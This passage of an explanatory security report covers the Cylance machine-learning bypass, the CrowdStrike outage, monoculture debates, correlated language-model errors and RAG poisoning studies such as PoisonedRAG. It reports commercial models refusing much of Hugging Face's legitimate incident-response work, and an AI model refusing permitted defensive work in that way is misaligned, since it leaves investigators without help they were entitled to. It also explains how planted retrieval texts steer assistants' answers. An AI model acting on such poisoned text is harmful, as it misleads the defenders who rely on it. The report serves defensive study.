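Skylight Cyber then tried the ten most common malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and reported success with all ten. In a larger test, up to 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as harmless. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The two companies may have used different malware. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker with a copy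 of the product can test altered files in private and discard the ones it detects.

BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was "universal". It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and that the product had separate controls on memory, scripts and devices. Skylight Cyber had run some of its altered tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them. This weakens BlackBerry's objection, but only for those tools. The 88.54% is the share of files that were scored as harmless, and some of them might have triggered another defence when run.

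### A quick patch for a lasting weakness

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight Cyber published it, and sent out a patch three days later. BlackBerry said that the software now looked for signs of tampering with a file's features, that the model now detected when a few features carried too much weight, and that the company had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Products that connected to Cylance's servers installed the patch automatically.

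Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw. The center expected the patch to stop the published text from working, but thought that the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar tricks. It also warned that attackers could probably use Skylight Cyber's approach to find weak features in other security products based on machine learning. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. It could not check Cylance's statement that the business edition was fixed.

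Customers were unlikely to find this flaw, because a wrongly cleared file raised no alert. Skylight Cyber found it by studying the software. Its evidence comes from tests, so it cannot show whether criminals had already used the same trick.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. The outage of 19 July 2024 happened because the sensor crashed while reading a faulty file of pattern-matching rules. The sensor also contains AI models, but they did not cause the outage, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the file as separate from them. Nor did the outage involve a detection error, such as mistaking an attack for something harmless or a harmless program for an attack.

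CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule introduced in February. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first, because the last field of every rule held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look up a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the last field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of its list, in memory it was not supposed to read. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

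Any of several checks could have prevented the outage or limited the damage.

| Missing or faulty check | What happened | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields and inputs when building the sensor | The mismatch went out to customers | Check in use from 27 July |
| Stop the sensor reading past the end of its list | A bad rule crashed the computer | Check added on 25 July |
| Test every field with a specific value | Test rules all had a wildcard in field 21 | Tests added for every field |
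| Validate rules against the inputs actually supplied | The validator assumed 21 inputs and passed the rule | New checks due by 19 August |
| Run each new rule in the sensor's own rule reader | The crash did not show up before release | New tests for every rule |
| Release rules in stages | Computers across the customer base received the rule together | Staged release, with more control for customers |

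CrowdStrike says that it released the rule partly because the rule type had passed a stress test in March and earlier rules of the same type had worked. All four earlier rules had a wildcard in field 21, so their success was no evidence that the field would work when a rule used it. The company's confidence resembles that of an analyst who stops checking an assistant's verdicts after a long run without problems.

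CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file did not revive computers that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that each machine had to be started in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, so that the file could be deleted. Staff had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, compared with the week before the update. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines working again by 24 July was probably lower.

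Cautious customers could run the sensor one or two versions behind the latest, which gave others time to find its faults, but that setting did not cover rule files. CrowdStrike has since let customers decide when and where to install new rules.

### The 2003 argument against monoculture

By then, security specialists had been arguing about shared software for two decades. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, but said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

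Geer and colleagues noted that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. An attacker who found one flaw could therefore use it on almost any computer. A worm, which is malware that spreads by itself, could then use each infected computer to attack others, which they called cascade failure. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but they don't help if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only diversity would help, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or critical industry.

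Neither Cylance's flaw nor CrowdStrike's caused a cascade, in which one machine's failure brings down the next. An attacker would have had to send altered malware to each Cylance customer, and CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file itself. But in both cases, a spare machine running the same product would have had the same flaw. In the CrowdStrike outage, a hospital's backup server would have crashed along with the main one if both ran the CrowdStrike sensor and were online that morning.

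### The case for sharing a product

In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. His example was an airline, which standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design fault grounds one of them. Aucsmith added that computers with the same operating system already differed in their defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls. This argument is weaker when the computers share a security product, because they then have that defence in common.

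Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004. His main objection, according to Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate* by the computer scientist Ed Felten, was that splitting the market between two operating systems would do little good. Attackers would learn to attack both, or would do enough damage by attacking one. His example was the Slammer worm, which disrupted the internet although it infected less than 0.2% of the machines on it. Felten agreed with both speakers. He thought that monoculture was dangerous and that its critics had no compelling remedy.

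Schneier (2010), one of Geer's co-authors, later qualified their argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but pointed out that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system had different settings, networks and security software, and defenders could quickly distribute patches and new signatures. He also argued that one system set up by experts could be much safer than two set up by people who knew each of them less well.

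A security vendor with many customers has a further advantage, because it can use what it learns from an attack on one to better protect the rest. CrowdStrike says it keeps its AI models current with telemetry from its sensors and findings from its analysts. If the market were divided among many small vendors, each would have less data unless they shared it.

The share of hospitals or airlines that depend on a product is a better guide to the danger than its share of all computers. Schneier took Storm's low infection rate as a sign that computers were more varied than the critics assumed. CrowdStrike's update also affected a small share, under 1% of Windows machines, but caused worldwide disruption because of who owned them.

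### Splitting computers between products and layering checks

An example with invented numbers shows what a second vendor changes. Suppose that 100 hospitals either all use one security vendor or split evenly between two. Each vendor has a 1% chance per year of an outage that stops all its customers, and the two vendors' outages are independent.

| | One vendor | Two vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals stopped per year | 1 | 1 |
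| Chance that at least 50 stop at once | 1% | 1.99% |
| Chance that all 100 stop at once | 1% | 0.01% |

Using two vendors is better than using one if the hospitals that keep working can take patients from the others, but worse if losing 50 hospitals is already a disaster, because a second vendor makes that almost twice as likely. Felten accepted a similar point about operating systems. He thought a little diversity might make the internet more vulnerable to attacks that flood it with traffic, which need only some of its computers, but less vulnerable to attacks that wipe disks.

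An organisation can split its computers between two security products or run both on every computer. Splitting limits an outage, because a faulty update to one product leaves the other half of the computers running. It protects much less against a blind spot, because an intruder who can fool one product only needs to find a computer that uses it. If both products examine every file on every computer, malware has to get past both, but a faulty update to either could crash every computer.

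Running the second check on a different machine avoids some of this trade-off. The CERT Coordination Center advised Cylance's customers to scan files at the email server or web proxy (a gateway for web traffic) as well as on the computer. A faulty scanner there might delay email, but it would not crash the laptops. The centre also told developers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

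Automatic updates involve a similar trade-off. They let Cylance patch its customers' software within three days, but they also let CrowdStrike crash millions of computers within 78 minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of those computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing a rule in stages leaves some computers without it for longer, which matters most when an attack is already spreading. But this rule was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm.

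### When a shared model refuses to help: Hugging Face, 2026

Besides blind spots and ordinary outages, defenders who use language models now face another kind of failure, in which the provider's service is running but will not process their evidence. The clearest account comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, whose systems AI agents attacked in July 2026.

Hugging Face's security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from the logs. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first used leading models hosted by their providers. The work required sending the models many real attack commands, pieces of malicious code and traces of the attackers' control systems. The providers' safety guardrails blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported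 that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attack data, including the passwords and keys mentioned in it, also stayed inside the company.

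The attackers turned out to be models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open-source models when the two companies made contact. This supports the account of what the team ended up using, but it doesn't confirm the details of the refusals. Hugging Face is the main source for those details, and it has a commercial interest in open models. One incident also cannot show how often guardrails obstruct investigators.

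The reason it gives is plausible, though. A request to explain a piece of malware can look the same whether it comes from a defender or from someone who wants to improve the malware. If a provider relaxes its guardrails for everyone, it helps attackers too. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the imbalance Hugging Face had described, in which guardrails delayed the defenders while no usage policy bound the attacker. A provider could make exceptions for verified security teams, but a team would need to arrange that before an attack.

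Refusals like these are hard to discover in advance because harmless test data may not trigger them. A SOC could use an assistant on routine alerts for months and not encounter a serious refusal until its first serious intrusion. Other customers of the same provider would probably encounter the same guardrails, and switching to a second commercial provider might not help if its rules are similar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing a commercial model on real malicious material beforehand and keeping a local or open-weight model available.

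A person who sees a refusal knows that the model has not examined the evidence, but an automated system may lose that information. Suppose a program sends 1,000 log extracts to a model, which refuses 50 because they contain attack commands. If the program collects only the model's findings, those 50 extracts drop out of the summary, although they are the ones most likely to matter. The program should list refused extracts as unexamined and pass them to another model or a person.

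A local model needs suitable hardware and staff who can run it, and the SOC has to install any improvements itself. In return, no provider can withdraw it or change its guardrails during an investigation. But if many SOCs keep the same open-weight model in reserve, they will also share its blind spots.

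## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Using a different language model from other organisations protects an organisation from their blind spots only if its model misses different attacks. Researchers have studied this mostly with exam questions, on which models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. The more limited evidence from security work also suggests that models share mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a second language model caught only about half of the harmful commands that the first had missed.

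### One hundred organisations and one attack technique

Suppose each of 100 organisations uses an AI tool that misses 5% of attack techniques, and an attacker picks a technique at random. On average, the technique gets past the tools of five organisations, whether they share one model or use 100 models whose errors are independent. But the number varies much more with a shared model, because the technique gets past either every tool or none.

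| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number exposed | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance that nobody is exposed | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are exposed | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are exposed | practically zero | 5% |

The number exposed has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2, when the models are independent, but it is always either 0 or 100 when the model is shared.

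The averages match only because the attacker chose at random. An attacker with a private copy of the shared model can try techniques on it first. If each of 20 techniques has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A technique that works on the copy also works against all 100 organisations, so the average number exposed rises from 5 to 64. Against 100 independent models, even an attacker who tested all 20 techniques on every model and picked the best one would expose only about nine organisations on average. Real techniques are often variations on each other, so 20 attempts may be worth fewer than 20 independent ones. But attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed.

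Economists and computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, and much of their theory is about hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than they would if each used its own, less accurate method. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that the shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each firm while making the group worse off.

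Monoculture also has defenders. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that when firms share an algorithm, applicants on average get jobs they like better. The number left without a job stays the same, because the number of jobs is fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that monoculture doesn't clearly make it more likely that every employer shuts out the same social group. This defence doesn't carry over to security, where the number of missed attacks isn't fixed, so missing an attack at one hospital doesn't protect another.

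### The study of 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake. The study uses data from two public leaderboards on how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. It leaves out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on those anyway.

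| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Each HELM question had three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had nine wrong answers. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

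Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face; HELM had no architecture data. The researchers' statistical model also implies that two language models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree more often, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13 on HELM, even when they come from different companies. A SOC that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

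Knowing which company made a model can also be a poor guide to how similar it is to others. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. If all the firms had shared a single model, 75% would have had none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but the models' choices were still far from independent. Some of the applicants with no interviews may simply have been a poor fit for the job.

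The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For a real attack, the only wrong verdict is "harmless", so two models that are both wrong always agree. The figure therefore doesn't show how often two security tools miss the same attack, which is what a SOC needs to know.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), addresses this question more directly. It found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If each model had answered half the questions correctly and their errors had been independent, the chance of all 37 getting a given question wrong would have been less than one in 100 billion. A few of those 160 questions may have had a mistake in the answer key.

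### Shared flaws or hard questions

Two models can fail on the same question without sharing a flaw, because some questions are hard for every model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this idea to research on software reliability. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in the 1980s why programs written by separate teams would tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson then tested 27 independently written versions of a program and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

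An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and two models each miss 2% of them. The other 10% are unusual, and each model misses 82% of those. Each model then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of attack, both models miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, of all attacks, compared with the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

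Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the leaderboard data. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study and Raghavan on the 2021 theory.) They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, predicted how often each model should be right, and checked how much correlation between models remained. On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some correlation remained among models that seemed to share a developer or model family.

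This doesn't prove that the HELM models are independent. The researchers had to infer which questions were hard from the models' own mistakes, so a flaw shared by every model would make the affected questions look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models appeared unrelated. Correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

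When two models miss the same attack, the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the logs don't contain the evidence, another model won't help and the SOC needs better telemetry. If the evidence is there and the models have learned to ignore it, a simple rule or a person might catch the attack.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss a share p of attacks, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. Then:

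P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

The first term is the share of attacks that both detectors would miss if their errors were independent. The second term is the extra share they both miss because their errors are correlated. It follows that the second detector will catch a share (1 − p)(1 − φ) of the attacks the first one misses. The table assumes that each detector misses 10% of attacks.

| Correlation of misses (φ) | Attacks both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches | Chance that an attacker finds a gap in 20 tries |
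|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 68% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 88% |

A manager who added a second model as a reviewer and assumed the two models' misses were independent would expect the miss rate to fall from 10% to 1%. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, it falls only to 5.5%. The gap widens when an attacker can make repeated attempts. An attacker who can test 20 independent techniques against both detectors has an 18% chance of finding one that beats both when φ is 0, and a 68% chance when φ is 0.5.

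### Shared misses on security tasks

Yang measured this on a task close to a SOC's work. Companies that let AI agents run commands often use other software to check each command first, in case it would delete a database or publish a password. Yang tested how well GPT-5.5, three of Anthropic's Claude models and a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text could do this check on 560 harmful commands.

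| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The first row implies a correlation (φ) of about 0.43. The second language model caught about 30 of the 59 commands that the first missed. The rules caught about 52 of the 59, although on their own they missed more commands than the model did. Misses were correlated in all six pairs of language models, including pairs from different companies.

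A tool's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other tools. When Yang added a set of patterns for cloud systems to the rules, the rules alone missed 20% fewer commands. But the extra patterns caught nothing that three language models together had missed.

The test probably overstates how well the rules work. Their developers had tuned them on one set of test commands and added missing rules after testing on another, and those two sets supplied 473 of the 560 harmful commands. On the third set, the rules missed 53%, and their misses overlapped more with the models'. No one adapted the commands to get past the checks, so these figures don't show how well either pair would resist a determined attacker.

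If security copilots' misses were as strongly correlated as those of Yang's language models, switching to a less popular model would give an organisation limited protection. Suppose an attacker finds a technique that beats a popular model with a 5% miss rate. A different model with the same miss rate would also miss it about 46% of the time.

Studies also find that different models miss some of the same software flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models looked for real vulnerabilities in published software. All ten found the same 21 and missed another 11, nine of which were in C code. *QuiLL* (2025) reports a strong overlap in the flaws that different models could detect and explain, and several flaws that none could explain. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found code samples that every model got wrong, including specialised security models of the kind the paper recommends.

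Models can also share weaknesses when they write code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six models 450 programming tasks, each with a security risk. The best model produced working, secure code for 25% of them, and most of the others did slightly worse. All six failed on 56% of the tasks, compared with the 18–26% expected if each had succeeded on 20–25% independently. Combining the models still helped, because at least one succeeded on the other 44%.

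The evidence on investigating alerts is less clear. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on system logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models' false alarms seldom overlapped. Of these, 350 were each raised by only one or two models, while 19 were raised by four or more.

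Anand and colleagues didn't analyse shared misses, and their published totals give only indirect evidence of them. In one set of logs, attackers moved from one computer to another 19 times. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick each caught one of these moves, so both missed at least 17 of the same moves. But two models that each missed 18 of 19 independently would also share about 17 misses, so the overlap shows only that both did badly. In an alert triage task, GPT-5 mini missed three of five staged attacks that the other four models all caught. Two of those four also flagged 86% of the harmless log extracts, so they may have caught the attacks largely by flagging almost everything.

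### When models disagree

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models made similar predictions, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Changing the prompt also changed a single model's predictions somewhat. Earlier research had shown that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* adds that ordinary training methods often fail to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

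*SoK* (2025) found that phishing detectors also disagreed substantially when tested on emails written by language models. Urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the phishing emails that one leading commercial detector missed than in those that both it and a leading academic detector caught. An attacker who wrote calmer emails might therefore get past some companies' filters but not others'.

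Even the same model can make different mistakes in different SOCs, because each SOC collects different logs and formats them differently. Anand and colleagues gave five models some of the same activity both as raw logs and in a shorter, processed form. GPT-5 mini caught all three attacks in the raw triage logs and none in the processed ones. Across the five models, only one of 75 false alarms appeared with both formats. Three attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model's blind spots depend partly on how it receives the evidence.

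This variety makes an attacker's private tests less useful, because an attack that works on one copy of the model may fail against a SOC that uses different logs, prompts and detection rules. It probably protects SOCs that build their own assistants more than those that buy a finished product, since customers of one product may share the vendor's prompts and log formats as well as its model.

How closely the security market resembles either column of the 100-organisation table depends partly on how many products run on the same model. Buyers can't tell this from product names, because two vendors may license the same model. Buyers also may not receive the model they ask for. When Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, the service supplied an older one for 50 of 112 batches of commands. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had answered.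 A SOC that relies on two different models should ask its vendors for this record.

### Choosing and testing a second reviewer

A SOC with two models also has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each model misses 10% of attacks and φ is 0.5. If the SOC investigates every alert that either model flags, it misses 5.5% of attacks. If it investigates only alerts that both flag, it misses 14.5%, compared with 10% for one model.

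Investigating every alert that either model flags is safer, but it produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of 3,000 harmless alerts a day, it raises 150 false alarms. Two models whose false alarms hardly overlap, as in Anand and colleagues' tests, would raise nearly 300. At 10 minutes each, the extra false alarms would take almost 25 hours a day to investigate. Anand and colleagues suggest combining models to reduce false alarms, but a SOC that does this by requiring both models to agree will miss more attacks.

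A majority vote among many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

People may also read too much into agreement between models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar models fail together, the result looks just like successful confirmation. Suppose that 1% of the alerts in a queue are real attacks, and each model gives the wrong verdict on 10% of attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. After one model says "harmless", the chance that the alert is a real attack is about 1 in 890. A second model's "harmless" verdict lowers it to about 1 in 8,000 if the models' errors are independent,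 but only to about 1 in 1,500 if the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5 for both attacks and harmless alerts.

The same problem affects a SOC that uses one model to audit another. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. If a triage model misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the auditing model also misses 10% of the attacks, with a φ of 0.5 between the two models' misses, the auditor will find only 45 of the 100. The SOC would estimate its miss rate at 4.5% when it is 10%.

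A SOC can measure how much a second model adds by giving both models the same planted attacks and counting how many of the first model's misses the second one catches. This takes many attacks. If the first model misses 10 out of 100 and the second catches five of those, the true share of such misses it would catch could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. With Yang's 59 misses, the range narrows to roughly 38–64%. The second model should judge each alert without seeing the first one's verdict, because models often repeat another tool's mistakes.

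On Yang's figures, a SOC that already has one language model should try a good set of rules before paying for a second model. Rules check for particular patterns and don't depend on what a language model has learned to flag. But they catch only the patterns someone thought to include, and an attacker who knows the rules can evade them. Gradient Institute recommends combining rule-based checks and human review with models that have meaningfully different training.

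## False entries in the material an assistant looks up

Using two different models offers little protection if both look up the same false record. An attacker who can add text to an assistant's retrieval store can influence its answers without altering the model. An analyst who records a wrong verdict there can do the same by accident.

### How retrieval works

Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose an assistant receives the 02:14 alert from the accounts department and searches the firm's records for similar cases.

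1. In advance, a program has split every document into short passages.
2. An embedding model has turned each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages about similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When the alert arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by how close the two vectors are.
4. The system puts the highest-scoring passages, often five, into the prompt and tells the language model to answer from them.

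Before the last step, some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each candidate passage and keeps the passages that best answer it.

The similarity score for a question q and a passage t is sim(f(q), f(t)), where f is the embedding model and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score measures whether the passage is about the same subject as the question, so a false passage can score as highly as a true one.

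### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain in *PoisonedRAG* that a planted text must both score highly enough for the system to retrieve it and lead the model to the attacker's answer. They built each text from a part that resembled the question and a part, written by GPT-4, that stated a false answer as fact. The texts gave the model no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would not detect them.

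The simulated attacker knew the exact question and could add texts to the store, but could not read the store or query the language model. In the harder version, the attacker also knew nothing about the embedding model. The three stores held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. The researchers chose 100 factual questions for each store and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.

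Results from the smallest store, Natural Questions (NQ), show why both conditions matter.

| What the planted texts did | Planted share of the five retrieved passages | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeated the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only stated the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The size of the store gave almost no protection, because the model received only five passages and nearly all of them were the attacker's. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions for HotpotQA, a store of 5.2 million passages.

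Three other defences failed. Rewording the question before the search only lowered the attack's success rate on NQ from 97% to 87%. Filtering out text that a language model scores as improbable didn't work, because GPT-4's false statements read as normally as genuine passages. Removing duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each text differently.

A SOC would also struggle to detect the attack through routine testing. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted texts changed none of the answers.

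### Later tests of the attack and its defences

The 97% figure does not hold for every system. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o mini in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, then added more correct passages about each question to the stores. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Store | Original study | Repeat with GPT-4o mini | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
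|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 97% | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 81% | 30% | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues think the lower rates in the unchanged stores are probably due to the different language model, as Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. In the original NQ store, a search without planted texts usually found only one correct passage. Rates fell further in the enlarged stores because these held several, which pushed most of the planted texts out of the top five. Poisoning is therefore most likely to work on subjects that a store hardly covers, which in a SOC would include new attack techniques and rarely used systems.

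Attackers can partly make up for this. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced *CorruptRAG*, which needs only one planted text per question. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one version of it still succeeded on 50% and 20% of questions in the two enlarged NQ stores. Two other published attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, did much worse than their inventors had reported. Both are meant to make a system refuse any question that contains a trigger word, but in the original NQ store BadRAG succeeded on 35% of questions and Phantom on 0%.

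Ordinary engineering choices can also weaken the attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many published attacks, including PoisonedRAG, lose much of their effect when a system splits documents into small passages and reranks them. Splitting can separate the false claim from the text that resembles the question. But Zou and colleagues' false statements were only about 30 words long and would probably fit into one passage, so splitting mainly hinders attackers who plant longer documents. Nie and colleagues also designed an attack that accounts for splitting and reranking, and it remained much more effective.

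TrustRAG was the strongest of the seven defences that Zhang and colleagues tested. It looks for clusters of suspiciously similar passages, then has the model resolve conflicts among the rest. It cut PoisonedRAG's success on NQ from 62% to 5%, but it also seems to reduce accuracy. When Phantom failed completely, the system was right 99% of the time without TrustRAG and 82% with it. A SOC may benefit less than these figures suggest, because the model needs some correct information for a false passage to conflict with, and its training does not cover details such as when a particular firm's accounts macro runs.

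How researchers count successful attacks can change which defence looks best. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested PoisonedRAG on a small Llama 3 model. They first counted answers that contained the attacker's words, as Zou and colleagues had done. They then used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table gives the results for 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each.

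| Defence | Answers containing the false claim | Answers endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |

TrustRAG appears useless by the first count, which treats an answer as a success for the attacker even if it mentions the false claim only to reject it. The instruction to be cautious worsened the results by both counts, which is a warning to any SOC that relies on a line in the prompt for protection.

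Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual similarity scores among the retrieved passages. It intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim when one passage was planted, but none when five were planted, probably because no genuine passages were left for the planted ones to stand out from. A vendor that tested only with one planted passage could truthfully advertise a 98% detection rate.

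### Machine-written threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, which SOCs collect from public reports, blogs and databases. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a language model could fake it convincingly. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early and much weaker relative of current models, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 reports on hacking groups. They then gave the model the first sentence of a genuine text, and it wrote a continuation. One continuation described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian, alongside accurate statements.

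Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 generated texts. They could not look anything up.

| Type of text | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine (280 judgements) | 206 | 74 |
| Generated (280 judgements) | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 79% of the fakes and 74% of the genuine texts. They were right in 266 of 560 judgements, or 47.5%, which is about as good as guessing. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match its own counts. Experienced people evidently could not tell the texts apart by reading them. At work they could have looked for a second source, which would quickly have corrected the claim about APT41. But in the study they knew that some of the texts were fake, and readers of a daily threat feed get no such warning.

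The researchers then fed a generated text into a program that extracts facts from reports and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The text was about the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders compromised widely used network software. Afterwards the graph listed "clicks an icon" as one of the attack's methods, and a search for attacks using that method returned SolarWinds.

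This shows that a false report can enter a knowledge base and be returned as an answer. It is still far from alert suppression, because the false entry was closer to nonsense than to something an attacker would want. Ranade and colleagues left more targeted changes, such as making a chosen address look harmless, to later work.

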